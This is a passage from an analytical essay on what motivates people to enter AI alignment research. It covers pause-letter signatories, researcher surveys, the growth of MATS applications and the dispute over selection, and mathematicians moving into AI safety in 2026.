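*Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports why some of the first signatories signed. The two MIT students emailed 143 people, mostly the earliest signatories with public addresses and others at MIT. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 of the contributors. Almost none had much hope of getting a six-month pause when they signed, and many were not mainly worried about existential risk.

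Some signatories objected to much of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, of Northeastern University, thought both its request and its reasons were wrong. Another signatory hadn't read all of it. They signed anyway because they agreed that companies were moving too fast, and because a famous letter might get attention.

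They wanted that attention for different purposes. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter would help companies justify being cautious, since a company that slows down alone falls behind. Alan Winfield wanted regulators to act. Struckman and Kupiec heard about problems including misinformation, unhealthy attachment to chatbots, lost jobs, the environmental harm of large models and the power of a few companies.

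The interviews cover only a small group who chose to reply, and signing a letter is far easier than changing careers. But applications to alignment programmes can also obscure differences in motive, because someone worried about misinformation and someone worried about extinction can both truthfully write that they want to make AI safe. Both have a mission motive in a broad sense, though they might want to work on very different problems and react differently to a new model that seemed more dangerous but no less truthful.

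New models had clearly changed some signatories' beliefs about the larger danger. Yoshua Bengio, who in 2014 had attributed the public's concern to too much science fiction, was among the first to sign. He has said that ChatGPT made him think human-level AI could be much closer than he had believed, and he later turned his research towards safety. He was already one of the most famous scientists in AI, so the prospect of a stipend or a better job can't have influenced him much.

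### Surveys of researchers

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, by Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, reports the fullest survey from these years. Their company, AE Studio, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers on their personalities and values in 2024, alongside a similar survey of effective altruists. The researchers scored higher than the general population on neuroticism, openness, conscientiousness and extraversion, with the largest difference in neuroticism. They valued compassion highly and tradition little. Most were under 30, and men outnumbered women nine to one.

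High compassion is consistent with entering the field because of its mission, and people prone to worry may well find arguments about catastrophe more gripping. But neither trait shows why someone entered. A compassionate, anxious person can take a job because it pays well, and nurses or climate scientists might score similarly on both traits.

The recruitment method also favoured certain researchers. Nearly all the respondents came through a post on LessWrong, a site that someone who had moved from an ordinary engineering job to a safety team might never read. AE Studio also offered to donate $40 to an AI safety organisation for each eligible respondent, which would appeal most to people who already wanted such organisations to have more money.

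Most survey respondents did not expect human-level AI within five years, but they thought most of their colleagues did. So even after ChatGPT and GPT-4, many people were working on alignment without thinking the danger was imminent. Newcomers who judged the mood from their colleagues' conversation could easily have overestimated how much urgency others felt. Respondents also thought their colleagues saw alignment and capabilities research as incompatible, when most did not.

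About 40% of respondents had been involved in alignment for at least two years. The other 60% had arrived since roughly early 2022, during either the Future Fund's brief life or the period after ChatGPT. Berg and colleagues released the anonymised data, so anyone can compare newer researchers with more experienced ones, but dividing them at two years would put recruits from before and after the FTX collapse in the same group. The groups, of about 75 and 50 people, would also be so small that the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if it was at least half a standard deviation.

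Interview studies have tended to leave out the people whose motives are most in doubt. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) draws on 17 interviews with experts whom the interviewer chose for their varied opinions and backgrounds, their seniority, and how easy they were to reach. Everyone he asked already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. The interviews can show how such people disagree about strategy, but not how many newcomers cared about something other than existential risk.

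A doctoral student in organisational psychology at Boston College took a more promising approach, inviting current and former AI safety researchers to confidential interviews about how they find meaning and motivation in their work. Including people who have left would help with the survivorship problem, and confidentiality gives people less reason to impress an employer. The study is mainly about how researchers keep going despite pessimism, long hours and a lack of feedback, rather than why they started. No findings appear to be public yet.

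### What the applications could still show

More people tried to enter alignment research in 2023 than in 2022, although charitable grants were harder to get. This is evidence against the idea that most interest had depended on FTX's money. A fair number of those who got into MATS would have accepted little or no pay. But this evidence doesn't distinguish people who were frightened by GPT-4 from people who were fascinated by it, or from engineers who expected safety work to lead to a good job at an AI company.

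MATS may already have better evidence in its past applications. It recruited for its winter programme in October 2022, just before FTX failed, and recruited again in April 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. Independent readers could remove the dates and any mention of particular models from both sets of applications, then code the reasons applicants gave and when they said they first became interested. If most of the April applicants had been interested for years, that would suggest ChatGPT prompted people to act more than it created new concern.

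Such a comparison would still have to account for the wider advertising in April and for applicants writing what they thought mentors wanted to hear. Tracking the applicants MATS rejected would help with the second problem by showing who kept working on alignment without a place in the program or a stipend.

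## Mass applications in 2025 and 2026 and the dispute over motives

MATS received 461 applications for its summer 2023 round and 1,454 completed ones for summer 2025, an increase of about 80% a year. The number of people it took rose only from 69 to about 100. A place had become hard enough to get that it looked good on a CV, and people in the field began to argue about whether the new applicants wanted to prevent a catastrophe or to work at an AI company.

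### How fast applications grew

The totals from 2024 onwards in this table come from MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* and its companion pages.

| MATS round | Applications | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | about 95 | 33% |
| Summer 2023 | 461 | 15% |
| Winter 2023–24 | 429 | 15% |
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 | |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 | |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | about 7% |
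| Winter 2025–26 | 1,296 | |
| Summer 2026 | 2,203 | 5.7% |

The last few rows are hard to compare because MATS changed what it counted. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, gave two acceptance rates for summer 2025 in the comments on his post *AI safety undervalues founders* (Kidd, 2025). MATS accepted 4.3% of the people who submitted the first stage, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. The 2026 figure, from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, is 126 offers from 2,203 applications, which includes everyone who submitted the first of three stages.

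The fairer comparison is therefore between 5.7% and 4.3%. If 1,454 people completed every stage in 2025 and the two acceptance rates are right, about 2,400 must have started. By that count, applications fell slightly in summer 2026 and the odds of getting in improved. If some of the 2,400 abandoned the form halfway, as they may have, applications could have been about level across the two summers. Either way, most of the growth had already happened by summer 2025.

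The larger pool was not obviously less qualified. Over the four rounds from summer 2024 to winter 2025–26, the share of applicants with a doctorate rose from 20% to 28%, while the share whose highest degree was a bachelor's fell from 44% to 35%. MATS's commentary describes a drift towards less credentialed applicants, but its table shows the opposite for those rounds. The doctoral share then fell to 8% in 2026, but that year's categories add up to only 75%, so the form probably recorded education differently.

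Some other programmes are larger but less demanding. By Kidd's count, the research programme SPAR accepted about 300 people in one round in 2025. SPAR is remote, allows part-time work and pays no stipend, so people don't join it for the money, though they may want the credential.

### Stipends, salaries and advertising

MATS paid its summer 2026 fellows $15,000 for 12 weeks, plus housing, meals, travel and a $12,000 computing budget. For the winter 2027 round, it is offering $19,200, or $6,400 a month, the same monthly rate as in summer 2023. The stipend fell between those rounds, so it can hardly explain why applications multiplied.

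A bigger reward may come after the fellowship. About three quarters of fellows continue into an extension, which MATS funds for another 6 to 12 months, and many hope for a job at an AI company, where pay can be extremely high. One alignment researcher estimated that he could very likely earn ten times his current income in a capabilities job, but said he would rather not die than have a few million dollars more. Most applicants to a training programme could not get such an offer, but *w*, the pay and standing that attract an applicant, has to include the chance of a salary like that later.

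Past fellows seem to value the credential. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery* describes a survey of 123 of them, who credited the programme more for connections and a stronger CV than for skills. The survey was voluntary, and MATS warns that such surveys favour the engaged and successful.

MATS advertised its winter 2025–26 round with the words "Launch your career in AI alignment, governance, and security". The slogan resembles the career posters in the Zambian experiment, which attracted applicants who were more talented but on average less concerned with other people's welfare. MATS also advertised its summer 2026 round on a mailing list for linguists, saying that applying took only an hour or two. An easy application attracts many people who are only mildly interested. They lower the acceptance rate, but they change who gets in only if selectors fail to spot them.

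### The exchange between Habryka and Kidd

In his November 2025 post, Kidd argued that AI safety gives too much status to researchers and too little to people who found organisations. He acknowledged a conflict of interest, since he is a founder himself. He wrote that mentor applications to MATS were growing by a factor of 1.5 a year and fellow applications even faster, while the number of researchers MATS put to work grew by a factor of only 1.25 a year.

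He also said he didn't really understand the worry that fast growth would dilute the field. If outreach attracted many weak candidates, he argued, programmes such as MATS could keep their standards high. He expected the larger field to achieve more even if the average researcher got worse.

Oliver Habryka, the grantmaker who had wanted to keep stipends below industry pay, replied that high standards would not hold. Not all rejected applicants leave. Many believe they deserve a place or a grant, so they learn what evaluators look for and supply it, which makes every sign of quality less informative. In the worst case, he thought, some would work to worsen the field's judgement so that they could get in. He compared this to the pressure on elite universities to lower admission standards and inflate grades.

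Habryka also likened grant rounds and programme applications to a market for lemons. In such a market, buyers who can't tell good used cars from bad ones offer an average price, so owners of good cars stop selling. Similarly, an evaluator who had read too many polished statements of concern about AI would give little weight to a sincere one, so people who could have shown real commitment would gain little by applying.

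Kidd replied that MATS had raised its bar with every programme for four years and that he felt little pressure from rejected applicants, though he acknowledged that Habryka had more experience of grantmaking. Habryka was astonished, and thought it obvious that the median participant had been getting worse for several cohorts. He wrote that by the end of the programme, half of the fellows "couldn't really tell you why AI might be an existential risk at all". He allowed that they might be better machine-learning researchers than the early fellows, but he was sure they contributed less to the field. He took MATS's belief that its standards had risen as a sign that applicants had learned to beat its tests.

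Kidd said that, in his experience, the claim about half the fellows was incorrect. He said the acceptance rate had fallen from 33% to 4.3% for fellows and from 100% to 27% for mentors, while job placements, coding test scores and mentors' ratings had all consistently increased. He also said MATS was getting better at finding what it calls Iterators, who run experiments within existing research agendas. A smaller share of each cohort were Connectors, who create new agendas, but he thought their number had generally grown with the programme.

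Kidd suspected that what Habryka had noticed was a shift from theoretical to empirical mentors. The average fellow now spent much more time on experiments and less on reading about AI safety strategy than three years before, and he thought this was good. MATS had often run strategy workshops and reading groups, but few people engaged with them.

Habryka was right that the acceptance rate proves little, since it would be expected to fall if a prestigious programme attracted people who optimise for its tests. Kidd later said he had mentioned the rate only to give the full picture. Habryka also argued that if more mentors wanted only machine-learning skill, and MATS sent them people who had it, their ratings would rise whatever happened to fellows' understanding of the danger. Kidd answered that this reading was basically correct, and that he saw the change as "a feature, not a bug".

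By this point Kidd and Habryka agreed that fellows were technically stronger and that a smaller share had much to say about strategy. They still disagreed about how many fellows failed to understand the basic argument, and about how much that mattered. Kidd said that most of the technical mentors Habryka rated highly seemed to care mainly about research ability and to think that strategy could be learned on the job. Habryka agreed that it often could, but he compared MATS to a hiring pipeline under pressure to produce "line-worker talent", and felt "very doomy" about recruiting people who did not seem to care deeply about existential risk.

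Some of the change also came from the programme itself. In its review of winter 2023–24, MATS had already planned to screen more applicants for software engineering ability and to change the format of its strategy discussions. Another commenter counted six mentors working on the theory of agency in an early round and two in the latest, although the programme had grown. A theorist with strong convictions might have found a mentor in 2022 but not in 2025, even if as many such people were applying.

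Stricter selection could make both men right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an applicant's test score is the sum of their skill and their preparation for it, and that these vary equally and independently. If a programme takes the top 33% of scores, the average fellow is 0.8 standard deviations above the average applicant in both skill and preparation. If it takes the top 4.3%, the average fellow is 1.5 standard deviations above in both.

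Suppose that people with a stronger mission motive tend to prepare slightly less for tests, with a correlation of −0.3, and that motive is unrelated to skill. The average fellow's mission motive is then 0.2 standard deviations below the average applicant's at the looser standard and 0.45 below at the stricter one. With the same pool of applicants, technical standards rise, as Kidd said, and commitment falls, as Habryka feared. But the correlation could easily be positive, since someone desperate to prevent a catastrophe has a strong reason to practise coding. In that case, stricter selection would raise both technical standards and commitment.

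### What fellows and mentors thought

One participant in the discussion, a fellow in both summer 2023 and summer 2025, guessed that the quality of fellows had declined slightly. A few people in the 2023 cohort had impressed him a lot, and fewer did in 2025, though the 2023 cohort also had more very incompetent people. He called Habryka's remark about half the fellows "sadly somewhat true" because some people he met in 2025 seemed never to have thought much about existential risk, but he believed most of that year's fellows were very concerned about it.

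He had also polled fellows in 2025 about Yudkowsky's new book on the danger of AI, and a significant minority seemed to have preordered it. That is a rough measure of concern, since plenty of worried people don't preorder books. In a follow-up post he wrote that people intensely focused on existential risk had been the exception in both cohorts. His comparison also starts too late to show much about the effect of the boom, because the earlier cohort applied just after GPT-4 came out.

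Another commenter thought the disagreement could be explained by early fellows varying more in ability. Early fellows, chosen more for their interest in a niche subject, might have been slightly worse on average than later ones chosen for coding, but included more of the very best. If a few outstanding people account for most of a cohort's influence, the early cohorts could have done more for the field despite a lower average. The commenter described this as mostly armchair reasoning.

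Another explanation was that most people who had cared about AI safety for years had already applied to earlier rounds, leaving fewer of them to apply to each new cohort. If so, the decline should slow once they have all applied, whereas under Habryka's explanation it should continue for as long as the programme gains prestige.

A mentor in the programme doubted that concern about existential risk was the right thing to look for in technical researchers. He preferred people who deeply wanted to understand how intelligence works, and thought the two traits were easy to confuse because one is sometimes a good sign of the other. He didn't find many such people at MATS either, and most projects at the latest poster session looked shallow to him. He recalled a three-month internship in 2017 that was spent largely sitting around and thinking, and produced only a few blog posts.

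He thought the programme's incentives were part of the problem, since projects that outsiders can easily assess help fellows' careers most. He had begun choosing fellows who seemed happy to think for the whole period without feeling pressure to produce anything. An applicant with no doctorate or coding skills replied that they had struggled to find any mentor who wanted that. Habryka partly conceded, saying that he had been describing the people he would hire for his own organisation and that he could get excited about a programme aimed at understanding intelligence.

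If the mentor is right, a survey showing that applicants had become less motivated by the mission would not by itself be bad news for research. That kind of curiosity might even have been more common in the lean years, when alignment offered little besides puzzles.

Others went further and argued that a researcher might not need to care about the danger at all. One pointed out that senior researchers have more good ideas than they can pursue, and that people indifferent to existential risk could build useful tools for them. A critic objected that anyone indifferent would take a better-paid job than building tools for alignment research. The reply was that people also work out of pride or curiosity, but the critic thought those were easier to satisfy by helping to build more powerful AI.

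The critic's argument is strongest for people who could get a capabilities job. It also depends on who directs the work. An employer can tell an indifferent engineer to build a monitoring tool and check that it works. A fellowship can't control what people do after they leave, so their motives matter more to it than to an employer.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Habryka and Kidd disagreed about a fact that MATS could check in an afternoon. It could ask departing fellows to explain, without the internet or an AI system, why AI might be an existential risk. Readers would then mark the answers without knowing who wrote them. A random sample of 40 fellows would be enough to distinguish a 50% failure rate from a 15% one. The two-cohort fellow suggested similar questions for applicants, such as why training might give a system a drive to seek power.

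Testing whether understanding has declined would be harder, because nobody can now test the 2022 fellows as they were then. However, MATS could have readers mark old and new application essays by the same standards, with all dates removed. The mentors' ratings that Habryka requested, broken down by mentor, would also help, because a mentor who has taught several cohorts can compare them by more consistent standards.

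None of this would measure motive directly, since a fellow can explain a danger well without caring about it. Sacrifices would be better evidence, for instance how many fellows with an offer from a capabilities team turned it down for worse-paid safety work. Testing the depletion explanation requires knowing when each applicant first became interested. If recent fellows who became interested early resemble the early cohorts and the rest do not, a shrinking pool of people with long-standing interest probably explains much of the change.

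If people learn to beat the tests, those who reapply should improve most on the parts that are easiest to rehearse. MATS encourages people to reapply and says it routinely accepts some who have applied many times. MATS (2026), a set of 31 analyses of its selection data completed in May, found that returning applicants did better than first-timers, mostly because they were more likely to pass the earlier stages. Rehearsal could explain this, but so could persistence or an additional year of research.

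### How MATS selected its 2026 fellows

The same analyses provide some of the missing evidence. For the summer 2026 round, MATS reviewed all applications centrally for the first time, instead of having each mentor's team review its own applicants.

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached review by mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
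| Ranked by at least one mentor's team | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

A language model first removed applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard, then graded the rest. For the empirical track, which three quarters of applicants selected, half of the combined score came from research skills, 35% from technical ability and 15% from soft skills. MATS multiplied the research score by 1 for directly relevant experience, 0.85 for related experience and 0.6 for distant experience. A research score of 80 in a distant field therefore became 48, which lowered the combined score by 16 points.

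This stage removed 1,187 people, more than any other stage, and the formula gave no weight to motive. The formula may have favoured committed people indirectly, because someone who has cared about AI safety for years is more likely to have relevant experience. But a machine-learning researcher with no interest in safety could have relevant experience too.

MATS tried to find out whether people were applying for what it considered the right reasons. It asked applicants to put AI risks in order, then gave each a theory-of-change score from 0 to 100 based on how closely their order matched a reference list. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* divided applicants into fifths by this score and counted how many in each fifth had been ranked by at least one mentor's team.

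| Fifth of applicants, by theory-of-change score | Average score | Share ranked by mentors |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 40.5 | 3.8% |
| Second | 57.9 | 5.3% |
| Middle | 69.7 | 8.4% |
| Fourth | 81.2 | 10.5% |
| Highest | 94.8 | 15.1% |

Applicants in the highest fifth were four times as likely to be ranked as those in the lowest, but mentors still passed over about 85% of the highest fifth. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises the relationship between score and ranking across all applicants. It is the probability that a randomly chosen ranked applicant has a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked one, with ties counting as half. A useless score gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one gives 1.

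The theory-of-change score had an AUC of 0.646, and the combined skills score had a much higher one, 0.82. The number of kinds of safety activity applicants had taken part in, such as courses and research programmes, had an AUC of only 0.525. MATS suggests this count is too crude, because it gives a serious project no more weight than a superficial course.

Years of involvement in AI safety had an AUC of 0.597. MATS calls this weak, but the margin of error overlaps with that of the theory-of-change score, so it may be nearly as good a predictor. It is also the closest thing in the data to a record of who was interested before the boom. Only 1,235 applicants gave an answer that MATS could convert into a number of years, and many of the rest may have had no involvement to report.

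Among 791 empirical-track applicants who reached the last stage, mentors tended to choose people whose list of risks resembled the reference (the theory-of-change score had an AUC of 0.612). The score itself may have influenced mentors if they could see it. MATS concluded that the score matters mostly before mentors see the applications, because low scorers tend to drop out earlier, but that seems overstated given this result.

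### Opinion, coaching and motive

The theory-of-change score is a doubtful measure of motive because it records agreement with a reference list. Someone deeply worried that a government will use AI to seize power may rank that risk first and lose points because the list ranks another risk first. A person who mainly wants a well-paid job can score 100 if they also find the standard arguments for extinction risk convincing. The signatories of the 2023 pause letter had very different worries and would have had very different scores.

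Mentors also come from the field whose opinions the reference list presumably reflects, so they may prefer applicants who think as they do, or just find those applicants' proposals easier to follow. The score could also reflect experience, since people who have already done safety research are more likely to know the usual order and to do well on skills. MATS could check this by comparing people with the same skills score but different theory-of-change scores.

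The ranking question is also vulnerable to coaching. Anyone who has taken an introductory course can guess roughly which order a safety programme wants, and others can get it from a language model. The highest fifth averaged 94.8, so hundreds of applicants nearly reproduced the list. Some of them must really hold those views, but reviewers can't tell which ones from the score. MATS also ran applications through a detector of AI-written text and found signs that reviewers were marking such text down without any explicit policy. It still recommends keeping the ranking question as a low-effort and effective screen. Since the analysis is online, future applicants can read that agreement helps, which should make the question less informative.

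Even so, these figures can be roughly compared with the earlier hypothetical boom, in which 2,200 people applied for 120 places. Selectors in that example had to favour mission-motivated applicants by about 2.4 to 1 to admit as many of them as in a quiet year. If the highest-scoring fifth of applicants in MATS's data were the mission-motivated ones, mentors ranked them at about 2.2 times the rate of everyone else, which is close to that threshold. The true ratio would be higher if mentors can recognise motive and the score is a noisy measure of it, but lower if mentors were responding to shared opinions.

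### Whether mentors' ratings can help

Mentors work with fellows for several months, so they should be able to judge commitment better than anyone reading an application. MATS asks them to rate each fellow's domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and mission alignment, and averages the four ratings. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* tried to predict these averages from application data, which in the later rounds included reviewers' scores for motivation.

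The data accounted for 8% of the variation in mentors' ratings in winter 2024–25, 34% in summer 2025 and 26% the following winter. These figures probably overstate how well the data predict ratings, because each calculation used only 55 to 67 fellows and five to nine features per fellow. With so few people, even random numbers would account for roughly 9% to 17% of the variation. No single feature was a strong predictor in all three rounds.

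Mentors rate only admitted applicants, who are far more alike than the full pool. Application data might therefore still separate the best candidates from the hopeless ones, even if it is useless for choosing among finalists, which is roughly what MATS concludes.

Mentors' ratings of mission alignment may also partly reflect their general impression of a fellow. In MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, a single general impression accounted for 60% to 69% of the variation in the four ratings, which would mean a correlation of about 0.5 to 0.6 between any two ratings if all pairs were equally correlated. Mentors who are pleased with a fellow's experiments apparently tend to rate the fellow's commitment highly too. MATS favours a halo effect as the explanation, which is at least as likely as a real link between talent and dedication among fellows.

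The ratings support neither side's account of how cohorts have changed. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* gives averages, out of ten, of 7.20 for summer 2024, 7.34 for the following winter and 7.16 for summer 2025, the latest three cohorts when Habryka and Kidd were arguing. These averages show no steady rise or fall, though Kidd may have meant technical ratings alone or a longer period. The next cohort averaged 7.52, but mentors change between rounds, and many probably judge fellows against the standard they have become used to.

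The best evidence for Habryka's worry about tests comes from the coding test that Kidd had cited, which is sold by the company CodeSignal. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found that scores on the test predicted who got in, with AUCs between 0.70 and 0.78 over three rounds, but were almost unrelated to mentors' overall ratings of the people admitted. The scores correlated negatively with mission alignment in all three rounds, at −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14. The first two correlations probably aren't due to chance, but the third could easily be.

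Among fellows, the best coders seemed slightly less committed to their mentors. Careerists practising harder for the test would produce this pattern, but so could admission, if MATS accepted people for either skill or visible commitment. Coding scores and some measure of commitment for rejected applicants would help separate these explanations. In May MATS recommended dropping the test or giving it less weight, though empirical-track applicants for winter 2027 who get far enough still take a three-to-five-hour coding assessment.

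## People leaving threatened professions for AI safety in 2026

In 2026 AI gave some people a new reason to consider alignment research by taking over the work they already did. Mathematicians are the best-documented case. In 2025, AI systems roughly matched the best high-school students in mathematics competitions. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns arrangements of dots on a plane and had been unresolved for decades. OpenAI's models had solved ten more major problems by early August, and in September an AI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

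In the terms used earlier, *o* fell for mathematicians because their best alternative to alignment research was usually to stay in mathematics. But the same results were also evidence that AI was becoming very powerful, so they could raise *m* too.

### What young mathematicians said

*Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs from nearly 60 institutions between 17 September and 8 October. Of the 266 who answered a question about staying in academic mathematics, 69.9% said they had become less likely to do so over the previous couple of months. Almost all respondents replied before 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 further solutions, so they may well have been more pessimistic by the end of the month.

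The survey did not ask where people would go instead. The closest evidence is in the written comments, of which Brandenberger and colleagues published a random sample of about half. Of the 29 published comments on careers, one mentioned AI safety. That person was considering the move if they became worried enough about existential risk and believed they could make a difference, so poor job prospects alone were apparently not enough. Another planned to ignore the threat and keep working until AI forced them out, and a third wondered about studying something more applied.

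Fear of extinction came up more often when respondents wrote about AI in general. One found it hard to worry about whether mathematics would be rewarding in ten years when they were more worried about whether anyone would be left to do it. Another felt like a dinosaur wondering whether the shadow of an incoming meteor would spoil a trip to the beach, but neither respondent mentioned changing careers.

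The 70% figure needs caution. Colleagues passed the survey on through department mailing lists and group chats, and mathematicians who were upset about AI had more reason to fill it in. Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey an informal temperature check. The figure also includes any decrease, so a student whose chance of staying fell from 90% to 85% counts the same as one who has decided to leave.

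A reporter for Understanding AI spoke to more than 20 mathematicians at their international congress in July and found them more cheerful. In *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, many expected AI to help with their research rather than replace them, at least for a while. The congress took place before most of the year's biggest results, and the interviewees included prominent professors. One of them, Jeremy Avigad, said that people early in their careers were generally more anxious because they were less established.

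Even a small share of departing mathematicians would matter to a field as small as alignment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mathematics has 10,000 graduate students and postdocs, that 70% of them become 10 percentage points more likely to leave, and that 5% of the extra leavers go into AI safety. An additional 700 people would leave mathematics and 35 of them would join AI safety, which is about 6% of the 600 technical staff in the 2025 headcount.

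Funding changes, as well as AI, are pushing young scientists out of universities. *Before the Exodus?* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026) surveyed 916 young biomedical scientists shortly after major changes to US science funding began in early 2025. Barely half said they were likely to remain in academia, a fall of 22 percentage points in six months. These scientists would make a useful comparison group for mathematicians displaced by AI, because losing a grant worsens a biologist's alternatives to AI safety work without teaching them anything new about AI. If displaced biologists were as keen on AI safety as displaced mathematicians, after allowing for their different skills, worse alternatives would be enough to explain the interest. A much stronger response from mathematicians would suggest that their beliefs about AI had changed too.

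### A Fields medallist joins OpenAI

The most prominent person to make the move is Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto. On 23 July he received a Fields Medal, often described as the Nobel Prize of mathematics, and announced at a press conference that he was joining OpenAI. The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken* also reported that he would work on AI safety there. Cohen's (2026) Wall Street Journal profile, *The Math Superstar Who’s Terrified of AI*, adds that he is taking leave from Toronto, so he may be able to return.

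Tsimerman has given several reasons. According to *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* (2026), he sees AI safety as the most important question of our time and thinks the best place to work on it is inside a machine-learning lab. He also thinks mathematicians can help explain how groups of AI agents behave and can look for proofs that such systems won't act in unintended ways.

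But in Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), published on the day of the prize, he predicted that AI would be better at mathematics than mathematicians within two years. He loves being the first to solve a hard problem in mathematics. He had stopped taking graduate students because he worried they would be preparing for a career that might not exist.

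The order of events suggests that he became alarmed about AI before it damaged his profession. In 2025 he co-wrote a paper classifying "omnicidal" futures, in which AI kills most or all of humanity. Early that year, AI systems were still struggling with high-school competition problems. However, he may have seen both threats coming, since someone who expected AI to become that dangerous could also have expected it to become very good at mathematics.

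Money was probably not his main reason for moving to OpenAI. As a graduate student he spent two months at the trading firm Jane Street and worked part-time for another investment firm, then chose mathematics because he preferred longer, freer projects. Spektrum's *Zukunft der Mathematik* reported that the move also brought him harsh criticism, so it was not an easy way to gain more prestige.

Tsimerman might have been ready for a change even if AI posed no danger. He has reconsidered his career after each big success. He gave up competitions after a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad because entering again could only spoil his record. Another mathematician, Peter Woit, pointed out that mathematics has no larger award for a Fields medallist to win, and that for a competitive person "the game is now being played very differently". That could explain why Tsimerman left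 mathematics, but not why he chose safety over capabilities research, which OpenAI would surely have been happy to let him do.

Tsimerman's reasons are weak evidence about other people's, and few mathematicians have a position as secure as his to return to. He may affect the size of the next cohort more directly, as a recruiter. He told Understanding AI, "I'm trying to direct people into AI safety as much as I can." In early August he helped organise a meeting of about 40 mathematicians at the offices of OpenAI, whose models had helped put their careers in doubt and which was offering some of them an alternative. They discussed the future of their subject, including the possibility of moving into AI safety.

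### Eminent recruits and strategic judgement

Tsimerman had thought about extinction long before he joined OpenAI, but in July another academic mathematician warned readers in AI safety that many colleagues were going there without having considered existential risk for even five minutes. They included top researchers, some of whom had led important groups for decades, and the mathematician expected many more to follow soon. Colleagues had stared in disbelief when the mathematician explained the argument to them a year earlier, and they still stared, but now they also asked what they should do.

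The mathematician named none of these recruits and gave no numbers. Apart from Tsimerman, the writer knew of no other academic mathematician who wrote about the danger in public, so it is hard to know what colleagues have privately considered. The best evidence in the account is that the writer talked to people they knew well, and about 20 came to put the chance of catastrophe above 5%. That suggests mathematicians will listen to a colleague they trust, but it does not show that any of them changed career.

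The writer mainly hoped to persuade academics not to join the leading AI companies, and saw getting them to work on alignment as a more ambitious, secondary goal. Someone replied that people find it easier to act on a suggestion than to refrain from something, especially when the stakes are so high that doing nothing feels unbearable. If so, a frightened mathematician with no other offer could easily decide that joining an AI company was the responsible choice.

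Wei Dai, an early writer on AI risk, argued more broadly that the people with the most strategic competence, meaning good judgement about which problems matter and what would help, had foreseen the danger and entered the field early. On his account, average competence falls as awareness spreads and more people enter. This is a selection effect like the depletion of long-interested people described earlier, but it concerns judgement rather than motive.

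The reply to Dai was that the average may not matter. Most people defer to those with more initiative, so a few able strategists can direct many people who have only technical skill. As an invented example, suppose a field grows from 100 people, 20 of them good strategists, to 1,000 people, 50 of them good strategists. The strategists' share falls from 20% to 5%, but there are more of them, and each can direct 19 people instead of 4.

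Dai answered that even the early entrants were far from competent enough for this to work. For example, he said that until late 2025 nobody had written down the fairly obvious distinction between safety problems that executives and governments can recognise and those they will overlook. They will probably hold back an AI system until the problems they recognise are solved, so solving one of these may just bring forward the release of a system that still has the problems they overlooked. A brilliant mathematician could do this while believing they were making AI safer.

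The reply works best for a junior engineer on a team with a good research lead, and much less well for eminent mathematicians. Someone who has spent twenty years choosing problems for a research group may see no reason to defer to a 28-year-old just because the 28-year-old has worried about AI for longer. At an AI company, the people directing the work also report to managers who have to sell products.

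Dai's premise is also open to doubt. People who entered early took an unfashionable argument seriously, which could reflect good judgement or a taste for unconventional ideas. No one has tested the strategic competence of successive cohorts, so both sides are relying on their impressions of people they know.

### New problems for mathematicians

In 2026 another mathematician launched Math for AI Safety, a public collection of open problems that grew out of a survey paper inviting mathematicians into the field. While the paper was in progress, Claude and GPT, the kind of AI models that had driven mathematicians to look for new problems, generated more than 100 pages of problems, arranged in eight research agendas. MIRI had tried to attract mathematicians with puzzles a decade earlier, with doubtful success.

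Not everyone who knows the older theoretical work well was optimistic. One person thought many of its problems were either too vague to have an answer or too hard to make progress on. Many involve proving things about computer programs, which vary so much that mathematicians can say little about all of them and make progress mainly on those with some extra structure. A longtime researcher doubted that anyone could point newcomers to the important parts of alignment at all, because so few people are willing to live with an unresolved question for years.

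An AI system can attempt any problem that is stated clearly enough for a mathematician to start work on it. A person who leaves number theory because models keep solving problems first may therefore find the same thing happening in alignment. People would still have to decide what the problems should be, but that is the philosophical work that probably put many mathematicians off MIRI's agenda. Tsimerman wrote in May that if problem solving disappears from mathematics, many who enjoy it most might not want to continue. They could lose interest in alignment for the same reason.

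A collection of problems is useful for recruiting because people can try it without resigning. A mathematician who spends a few months on one of the problems can find out whether they like the work and are good at it, and so can a potential employer. The employer could also see who keeps going without pay. At least one postdoc in mathematical physics was already leaving for AI safety that summer, but nobody seems to have counted how many others have followed.

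### Experienced professionals changing career

People in other professions were also trying to enter AI safety. In 2026, interviewers spoke to 18 experienced professionals who were seriously attempting the move, along with 7 organisation leaders and recruitment specialists. The professionals had worked for an average of 15 years, in fields including technology, law, government and health care. Thirteen of them described the move as their most complicated career change.

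They mostly said they were concerned about existential and catastrophic risk and wanted to use their experience on something that mattered. Some felt more responsible because they had become parents or worked close to the technology. Their sacrifices are better evidence of their motivation than these statements. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families, and most of the group had put in hundreds of hours of courses, applications and unpaid projects.

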